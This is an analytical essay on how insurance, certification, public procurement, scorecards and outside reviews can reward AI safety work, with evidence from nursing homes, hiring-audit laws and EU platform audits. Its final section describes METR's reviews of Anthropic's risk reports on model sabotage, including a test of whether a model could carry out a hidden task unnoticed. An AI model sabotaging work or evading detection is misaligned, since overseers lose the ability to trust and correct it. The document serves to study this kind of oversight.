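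Insurers want accurate audits because they pay the claims if an audit misses a company's carelessness. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses this argument to favour compulsory liability insurance over certifiers that developers choose and pay. Competition could still weaken the checks if insurers win customers by asking fewer questions.

The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to missing data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, which leaves insurers with little to base a price on. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*,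 argue that independent verification would give insurers a basis for judging catastrophic risks. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of verification.

Start-ups including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to help insurers price AI risk, according to a LawAI blog post. AIUC plans to combine insurance with auditing and testing, and Upstarts Media found that founders' reactions ranged from optimism to complaints about a "new racket". Miles Brundage, whose team proposed the AI Assurance Levels, expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI developers or companies that rely heavily on AI. But his institute receives money from AIUC, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These forecasts and business plans don't show that an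 audit has lowered any frontier developer's premium.

Supporters often cite cyber insurance as a precedent. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that cyber insurers charge firms with good security less and turn away those with bad security. This is some evidence that insurance changes what companies do, but they may have adopted the same precautions anyway as attacks became more common.

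Insurance is weakest against catastrophes. Under a policy with a $1 billion limit, an insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so the premium doesn't reflect most of the harm from the larger disaster. Tomei and colleagues also warn that because many companies build on the same few models, one flaw could cause losses across whole industries at once. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

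Trout (2024) instead proposes requiring developers of large models to pay the government a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). But if compute alone determined the fee, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size. To offer a discount for better safeguards, the government would need someone to check them.

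### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would get protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. The proposal involves no insurer. The government could offer this protection without spending much, because the cost falls on victims who can no longer recover their losses from the developer.

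An early version of California's SB 813, dated March 2025, went further and gave anyone sued over a certified AI system a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee feared that certified developers would do the minimum, and that their customers would avoid looking for dangers in case knowing about them made a later accident seem intentional.

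A hypothetical example shows why the size of the protection matters. A certified developer expects to pay $20 million in damages and could cut that to $10 million by spending another $5 million on safety.

| Effect of the certificate in court | Damages the extra work would save | Does the extra work pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Yes |
| Defeats 10% of claims | $9 million | Yes |
| Defeats 60% of claims | $4 million | No |
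| Defeats every claim | Nothing | No |

Generous liability protection encourages developers to meet the certifier's standard but discourages them from exceeding it. It increases overall safety spending only if the standard requires more spending than the threat of lawsuits would have prompted. That could well be the case if victims struggle to prove that an AI system caused their losses, since developers would then have little reason to fear lawsuits.

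The bill's author soon agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains neither protection. It provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Lawyers for consumers had argued in 2025 that courts could already take such standards into account, so the clause may add little. It could also help victims, because an audit that found problems is relevant too, so a developer that expects bad findings has a reason to avoid a voluntary audit.

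Connecticut offers a small reward with more conditions. The state Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. A company sued by a private party over injury or property damage could show the court that one of these organisations had verified its model, but only if the harm fell within the scope of the verification. The company would lose that right if it had acted recklessly, failed to make a correction the verifier required, or materially misrepresented information to the verifier. The verification would not help in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

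Under the misrepresentation rule, a company caught lying also loses the reward, as the model of honest spending requires. But victims may struggle to prove the lie because the company holds most of the evidence. The pilot starts on October 1, 2027, and the state must evaluate it by the end of 2028. Few lawsuits over verified models are likely to have finished by then, so the pilot will provide little early evidence about this problem.

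Ohio has offered a similar reward for data security since November 2018. A business sued over a data breach has a defence against tort claims if it maintained a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from the US standards agency NIST. It doesn't need a certificate or an outside audit beforehand, so it mostly relies on its own judgement that it qualifies and may learn only in court that it was wrong. Utah passed a comparable law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a narrower one that protects businesses only from punitive damages.

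These laws could make firms more secure, or they could mainly benefit firms that already had good programmes. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare the change in firms' security after each law with the change over the same period in states without one. Reported breaches alone would be a poor measure of security, because firms with better monitoring detect more of them.

### Would developers pick the most lenient certifier?

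Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks they would, and gives credit-rating agencies as the main example in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to packages that didn't deserve them. Government approval of the agencies didn't prevent this, because refusing business would have lost them customers immediately, while any penalty was years away and too small to threaten their survival.

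Scholl expects AI certifiers to compete on speed and cost in the same way, while meeting only the government's minimum rules. Some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since other people would bear much of the risk. Someone buying a building, by contrast, wants strict fire codes because their own property could burn down.

Supporters reply that certifiers have an incentive to stay independent because they could lose their licences. In the marketplace described in Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, verifiers lose their licences if they are no longer independent of industry, and certificates are revoked for models that fall below the standard. Fathom expects a "race to the top" because developers with a respected certificate would attract more customers. Fathom has an interest in the outcome. It sponsored SB 813, and in 2025 it told California legislators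 that it was one of only a few organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

The threat of shutting down a lenient certifier will push developers toward a strict one only if the shutdown is likely enough. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $10 million to a developer. A strict certifier requires $6 million of safety work and a lenient one requires $1 million, so the developer gains $4 million with the strict certifier and $9 million with the lenient one. If the state shut down the lenient certifier and cancelled its certificates, the developer would lose the $10 million. The strict certifier is therefore the better choice only if the chance of a shutdown exceeds 50%. A regulator that waits for a disaster before checking its certifiers is unlikely to make the risk that high.

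Fathom now supports compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and would reserve the voluntary system, with its rewards, for harm to people and property (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, June 2026). This would prevent a dangerous developer from opting out, but not from shopping around for a lenient verifier, which is also a risk under the Illinois law. Fathom does support licensing and protections against conflicts of interest, and it criticises OpenAI's proposal that developers retain their own auditors without these safeguards.

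A more direct solution is to take the choice of certifier away from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Scholl objects that assigning certifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But certifiers could compete on accuracy instead if an AI regulator gave more work to those whose findings a second check confirmed, much as the Gujarat trial paid auditors bonuses for accuracy.

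### Public contracts and the Cyber Essentials scheme

A government can reward assurance by buying only from suppliers that have it. The UK has done this in computer security since 2014 with Cyber Essentials, a certificate that suppliers need for some government contracts involving sensitive or personal information. Smaller firms that certify their whole organisation can also get free cyber insurance.

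Cyber Essentials has two tiers with the same security requirements. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire about controls such as firewalls and software updates, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. The basic tier is close to a self-report, because an assessor who sees only the questionnaire can spot an inadequate answer but may miss a false one.

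The UK government cites insurance data showing that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims. Selection alone could produce this difference. Suppose careful firms have a 0.8% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance. If only the careful firms apply for certificates, certified firms will make 92% fewer claims even if none of them changes anything. The government's 2024 impact evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews, which can show that users believe the scheme helped them but can't rule out selection. Some firms presumably did improve, since they had to put the controls in place to pass.

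Comparing the two tiers wouldn't isolate the effect of testing either, because firms choose their tier and those confident of passing a test are more likely to pay for one. The government could solve this by offering free Plus tests to a random sample of firms applying for the basic certificate, and telling those firms before they answer the questionnaire. All the firms would be eligible for the same basic rewards, so a later difference in insurance claims would show the effect of expecting a test. Surprise tests on another random sample would show how many questionnaires contained false answers.

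Public buyers of AI could copy the contract requirement fairly easily. The certificate would have to cover the company's practices as well as the product, or a developer could sell the government one well-tested model and neglect its others. The contract would also have to be large enough to pay for the extra safety work, which may be difficult for a government that is a small customer of a large developer.

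### What happens when nobody checks?

American nursing homes show how self-reports can distort a reward. Since 2008, the federal government has given each home an overall rating of one to five stars. Inspectors' findings set the starting score, and a home can gain or lose stars for its staffing and for measures of residents' health. For years, homes reported the data for both themselves, so a home with three stars from inspectors could reach five through its own figures.

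Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, estimated that one-star nursing homes lost about 8% of their market share after star ratings began, while five-star homes gained about 6%.

Payroll records later showed that some of the figures were unreliable. After the government began using these records to measure staffing, Kaiser Health News found in 2018 that seven in ten homes had lower staffing than under the old method, with an average fall of 12%. Dishonesty doesn't explain the whole gap, because the old figures covered only the two weeks before an inspection, when a home might have brought in extra staff.

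In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare*, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) used hospital claims to identify 150,828 falls that seriously injured nursing home residents between 2011 and 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some omissions were probably due to poor record-keeping, but each one made a home look safer than it was. An AI company rewarded for having few safety incidents would have the same reason to overlook some.

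Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) looked more directly for deliberate inflation in *Winning at All Costs*, using data on California nursing homes from 2009 to 2013. Homes that stood to gain more money from a better rating were more likely to improve their self-reported scores, and they estimated that at least 6% of homes were probably inflating them. This estimate comes from a statistical model, so it is less certain than the count of missing falls.

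Subsidies invite a different kind of exaggeration, because a company can relabel ordinary spending as the kind that qualifies. China gave firms a lower tax rate if their research and development spending exceeded a set share of sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending firms reported. The tax cut also increased genuine research. AI developers would find relabelling at least as easy, since making a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more profitable. An assessor could check that the money was spent, but would still have to judge how much of the work the company would have done without a subsidy.

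None of these evaluations compares assurance alone, a reward alone and both together. The change to payroll records comes closest to isolating the effect of assurance, because nursing homes still competed for the same star ratings while the evidence behind those ratings improved. But the government changed the rules nationwide at once, so no homes remained under the old system for comparison.

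## How companies responded to public scorecards and audit laws

The evidence on how AI companies respond to scrutiny, like the nursing-home records, lacks a comparison group. Since 2023, researchers have scored what these companies publish, and New York City and the European Union already require audits of some algorithms. Researchers can use a scorecard to compare a company with its rivals or its own past, but not with what it would have done without the scoring.

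### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models can and can't do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

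One scorecard split the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item describes. Press reports and leaks didn't count. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

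A company that scored zero may still have guarded its model weights. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests, but not on most of their other commitments, and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Several signatories also do little model development and have few weights to protect, so some of the promises fit them poorly.

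Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but they also had more time. The first seven companies signed in July 2023, 17 months before the cutoff, while Apple signed in July 2024 and had five months. The six top scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and they have more staff to write disclosures.

It is harder to say whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues didn't score what the companies were doing before they signed, and part of their search went back to the start of 2023, about half a year before the first signatures. Companies could therefore earn points for things they were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had described outside testing of GPT-4 in a system card in March 2023. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report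 after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the commitment changed.

### Why documents can't settle the matter

Suppose one developer reviews the safety of every launch but publishes nothing about it, while another publishes a review policy but skips the reviews when it is busy. A scorecard compiled from public documents would rate the second developer higher. More careful scoring wouldn't help, because only the companies' internal records show whether the reviews took place, and only an assessor with inside access can read them.

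In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale when they searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Some of those companies may be managing the risks without disclosing it, and some that acknowledged risks may be doing nothing about them, so Saeri and colleagues call disclosure an imperfect proxy.

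They also cite a study of greenhouse gas emissions that avoided this problem. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Unlike AI scorecards, the study had a comparison group that didn't face the requirement and measured an outcome other than the quality of the disclosure. The result is encouraging evidence that publication can change conduct, but emissions are much easier to measure than the care a company takes before launching a model.

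### Frameworks that are hard to break

A scorecard can establish what a company has promised, which an assessor needs to know before checking whether the company delivered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

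Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Scores were low partly because the companies were judged against industries such as nuclear engineering, which has had decades to develop its methods, while AI developers have had a few years. To make a comparison that doesn't depend on other industries, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would score 51%. On governance, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Governance covers matters like who can stop a launch and whether anyone audits the process, and improving it requires no scientific breakthrough.

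The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for assurance than their scores. Under many of them, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". An assessor can check whether a company paused after a model passed a certain test, but a company that committed only to consider pausing can keep its word without ever doing so. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

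California's frontier AI law, SB 53, may reinforce this vagueness. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. They can't tell whether the companies feared enforcement, worried about competitors or had learned that an earlier promise was impractical. A public log of changes, with reasons, would make this easier to judge.

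### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times, provides the best before-and-after record. It scores developers out of 100, with one point for each listed piece of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data, their risk test results, or their whistleblower policy. The fourth column below gives the average score for the six companies that appear in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

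| Edition | Companies | Average score | Average for the same six | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 54 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 43 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

Companies improved at first. All eight developers in both of the first two editions of the index raised their scores, according to Stanford CRFM (2024), the university centre that runs it. Much of the gain came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked each company to fill in a report. In these reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 items on average.

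This is fairly good evidence that asking companies for information makes them disclose more. The 14 companies wrote their reports for the index, within about six months of the first scores, and it is hard to think of another reason why they would all have released so much information in the same format at the same time. Some of the information mattered little, though. For example, several developers earned points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

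The six companies' average score rose by 18 points in 2024, then fell by about 11 in 2025. The fall is partly because the researchers rewrote the index and made it harder. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised items were stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

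But some companies disclosed less in ways that a stricter marking scheme can't explain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared answers on the items that had not changed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), then stopped giving a figure. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4.

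Participation fell as well. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports. In 2025 they contacted 23 and seven did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Companies that refuse face no penalty under the index except the risk that the researchers will compile a less complete report for them.

The scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't. They may have been more open to begin with, but they could also supply facts that no outsider would have found. After the researchers sent out draft scores, companies corrected and added to their answers, and the average rose by almost 10 points. Anthropic's score fell from 51 to 46 between 2024 and 2025, but it also stopped writing its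 own report in that period, so the drop is weak evidence that it became more secretive.

### Who responds to being scored?

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and the image generator Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. Every company faced the same index and publicity, so the index alone can't explain the spread. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes it to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

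Customers may explain some of those choices. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has more reason than a private user to ask how the developer made it. This fits the argument that purchasing departments could reward assurance even if ordinary subscribers never read a report. But the pattern is only a correlation among 13 companies, and Amazon, which also sells its models mainly to businesses, scored 39.

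The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If they are right, a public scorecard pushes companies to meet only a rather low minimum standard.

The index does seem to have led companies to disclose some information on security, where Wang and colleagues had found almost nothing. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two studies cover different companies and apply different criteria, so the increase is smaller than it looks. Still, it supports the idea that many of the earlier zeros were given to companies that had security measures but hadn't disclosed them.

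None of this is evidence about safety spending, because most of the 100 items concern things like data sources, energy use and customers. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. A developer could gain a dozen points in a week by publishing facts it already has, without making its models any safer.

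### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more directly with safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

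| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The institute says it aims to create reputational pressure for higher standards. Between these two editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. This suggests the pressure did little to raise standards, although two new indicators, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents, may have lowered some grades. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a small change in a grade may reflect a change in their priorities.

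Companies have at least become more willing to answer questions. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time in the winter edition. But the institute counts both taking part and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which it organised, as indicators in its grades. A company can therefore raise its grade slightly by cooperating with the institute and agreeing with its views.

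The clearest changes in conduct have been for the worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-graded companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The prospect of a lower grade evidently didn't outweigh the disadvantage of stopping while rivals continued. Players in the AI race experiment similarly tended to follow their rival's last move.

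Legal deadlines may have had more influence. As American and European rules approached, five developers published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, matching a category in the EU's code of practice. The code probably prompted this addition, because the wording matches as well as the timing. The addition changed the contents of a document, and the institute's reviewers complained that the fuller frameworks still often lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a launch.

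### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced an audit law for automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main result is an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law relies on publicity and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, doesn't require an employer to do anything about a poor ratio.

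Little information from these audits has reached the public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

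It would be natural to read these figures as mass disobedience, but they don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, lawmakers narrowed the scope late in the drafting. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and they don't have to publish that decision. An employer with no audit on its website could be in any of these positions:

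| Reason for the silence | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool, but people make the decision and the tool is only one minor factor | No |
| It commissioned an audit but never posted the results | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool without an audit | Yes |

All four look the same from outside. If none of the 373 employers without a published audit used a covered tool, every employer in the sample that had to publish an audit did so. If all of them used one, 95% of the sample was breaking the law. If 100 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the compliance rate was 18%. The study can't narrow this range because nobody has a list of which employers use which tools. Its title refers to this problem, that failing to find an audit doesn't establish a violation.

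The same discretion could distort the results that employers publish. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer that got a bad result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool and post nothing. Applicants couldn't tell that a bad result had been withheld, so unravelling fails here too.

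Published audits aren't necessarily comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring decision it is part of.

### Checking the enforcer

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller criticised both the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

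This audit included something close to a back-check, in which the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. The staff identified at least 17 potential violations where the city had flagged one problem, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If all 17 were violations, the city had caught about 6% of them. Some may not be violations, since the Comptroller's staff also had to judge which tools the law covers.

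*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide by an IT services company, says the city depended heavily on complaints and received only two in two years. Rejected applicants who don't know that software screened their applications have no reason to complain about it. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit.

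A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost an employer more than $500,000. There were only two complaints in two years, however, so an employer could reasonably treat the expected fine as close to zero. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A sharp rise in posted audits after stricter enforcement would be good evidence that employers had previously seen little threat of detection.

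The law probably caused most of the 18 audits, since they follow the format it prescribes. Researchers don't know whether it made hiring fairer. Some employers may have fixed biased tools before an audit, and others may have stopped using a tool or reduced its influence to avoid being covered by the law. To detect such changes, researchers would need to know which tools employers used before July 2023 and how those tools treated applicants.

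The Illinois AI law should make it harder for developers to hide information by staying silent, as employers in New York can. It applies to a handful of large developers that outsiders can mostly identify, so a missing report would be noticeable. A developer that wanted to hide something would have to use redactions or a loosely worded framework.

### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for frontier AI because it requires audits of how large technology companies manage risks. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and X, must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with its duties as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the rating is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it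 will change or justify not following a recommendation.

In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors said that several of the largest platforms had failed some of their duties. By contrast, most pollution auditors in Gujarat's ordinary system wouldn't report failures at the factories that paid them. Auditors who report some failures may still miss or soften others, however, and the law doesn't provide for back-checks.

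The platforms' replies list the changes they promise to make, which is a better record of responses than any of the AI scorecards offers. But these promises are still self-reports until someone checks them, and the obvious person to do that is the next year's auditor. A researcher could follow each negative verdict through successive reports and count how many became positive. Even then, the audit might not have caused the improvement, because the European Commission was questioning and investigating many of the same platforms at the same time.

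X's case shows why it is hard to attribute a company's changes to audits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue verification badges, its poor public archive of advertisements, and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. So the audits didn't start the case, and if X changes its badges now, the fine is a likelier reason than an auditor's recommendation.

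Researchers could also compare each such decision with the audit verdict on the same duty for the same period, to find breaches that auditors had passed. A mismatch might mean that the auditor was lenient, that the platform changed its product after the audit, or that the Commission interpreted a new law more strictly than the auditor did. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* notes that laws often don't make clear what it means to "audit" an AI system, and cites the Digital Services Act as an example. Without an agreed test, two competent people can disagree about whether the same advertising archive complies.

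Comparing platforms just above the 45 million threshold with platforms just below it can't isolate the effect of the audits, because a platform that crosses the threshold also has to assess its own risks, open data to researchers and answer to the Commission directly. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $600 million, two hundred times the maximum for a repeat violation under the Illinois law. If the larger platforms behaved better, the cause could be the auditors, the regulator or both.

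## Outside reviewers inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies have also voluntarily let in outside reviewers, who can read internal records that the compilers of public scorecards never see. Most of the published cases involve METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they could be. METR takes no payment from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Donors cover its other costs, and METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't have to please a paying client, but it still needs each company's permission to do a review.

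### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and let METR interview key employees. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and shared the questions from a staff survey for the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

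| Review published | Subject | What Anthropic changed | Did METR check the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Revised the report; METR's significant objections fell from six to three, minor ones from 17 to nine | Yes, in the published version |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised the report; METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones | Yes, in a revised draft |
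| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR expected it to correct two statements | Not before publishing the review |

METR checked most of these changes, but they were all made to a document. One of the significant objections it dropped in March was that Anthropic hadn't clearly explained which abilities a model would need for sabotage. A company can fix that by rewriting a passage, without changing how it trains or safeguards the model.

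The clearest mismatch with Anthropic's account involved a survey of 16 employees, which the company used to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met that threshold, though five had at first answered that it probably would within three months or already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published statement inaccurate.

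The survey would have been weak evidence even with 16 clear answers, because the lowest answer participants could choose was "<50% chance". If every participant had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion, because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up a METR review as questioning the method but affirming that risk is low. That summary would fit most METR reviews, and a reader who saw only the verdict would miss the criticism.

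METR learned about the unanswered question because Anthropic volunteered the information. During the March review, the company had also told METR about problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model had probably performed worse than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A company that wanted to mislead its assessor could have withheld the information in both cases.

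METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Another METR team assessed the company from August 12 to October 29. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this team interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, including results from unreleased models.

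METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated one for automated AI research.

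METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while a recent Anthropic system card had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. METR's margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.

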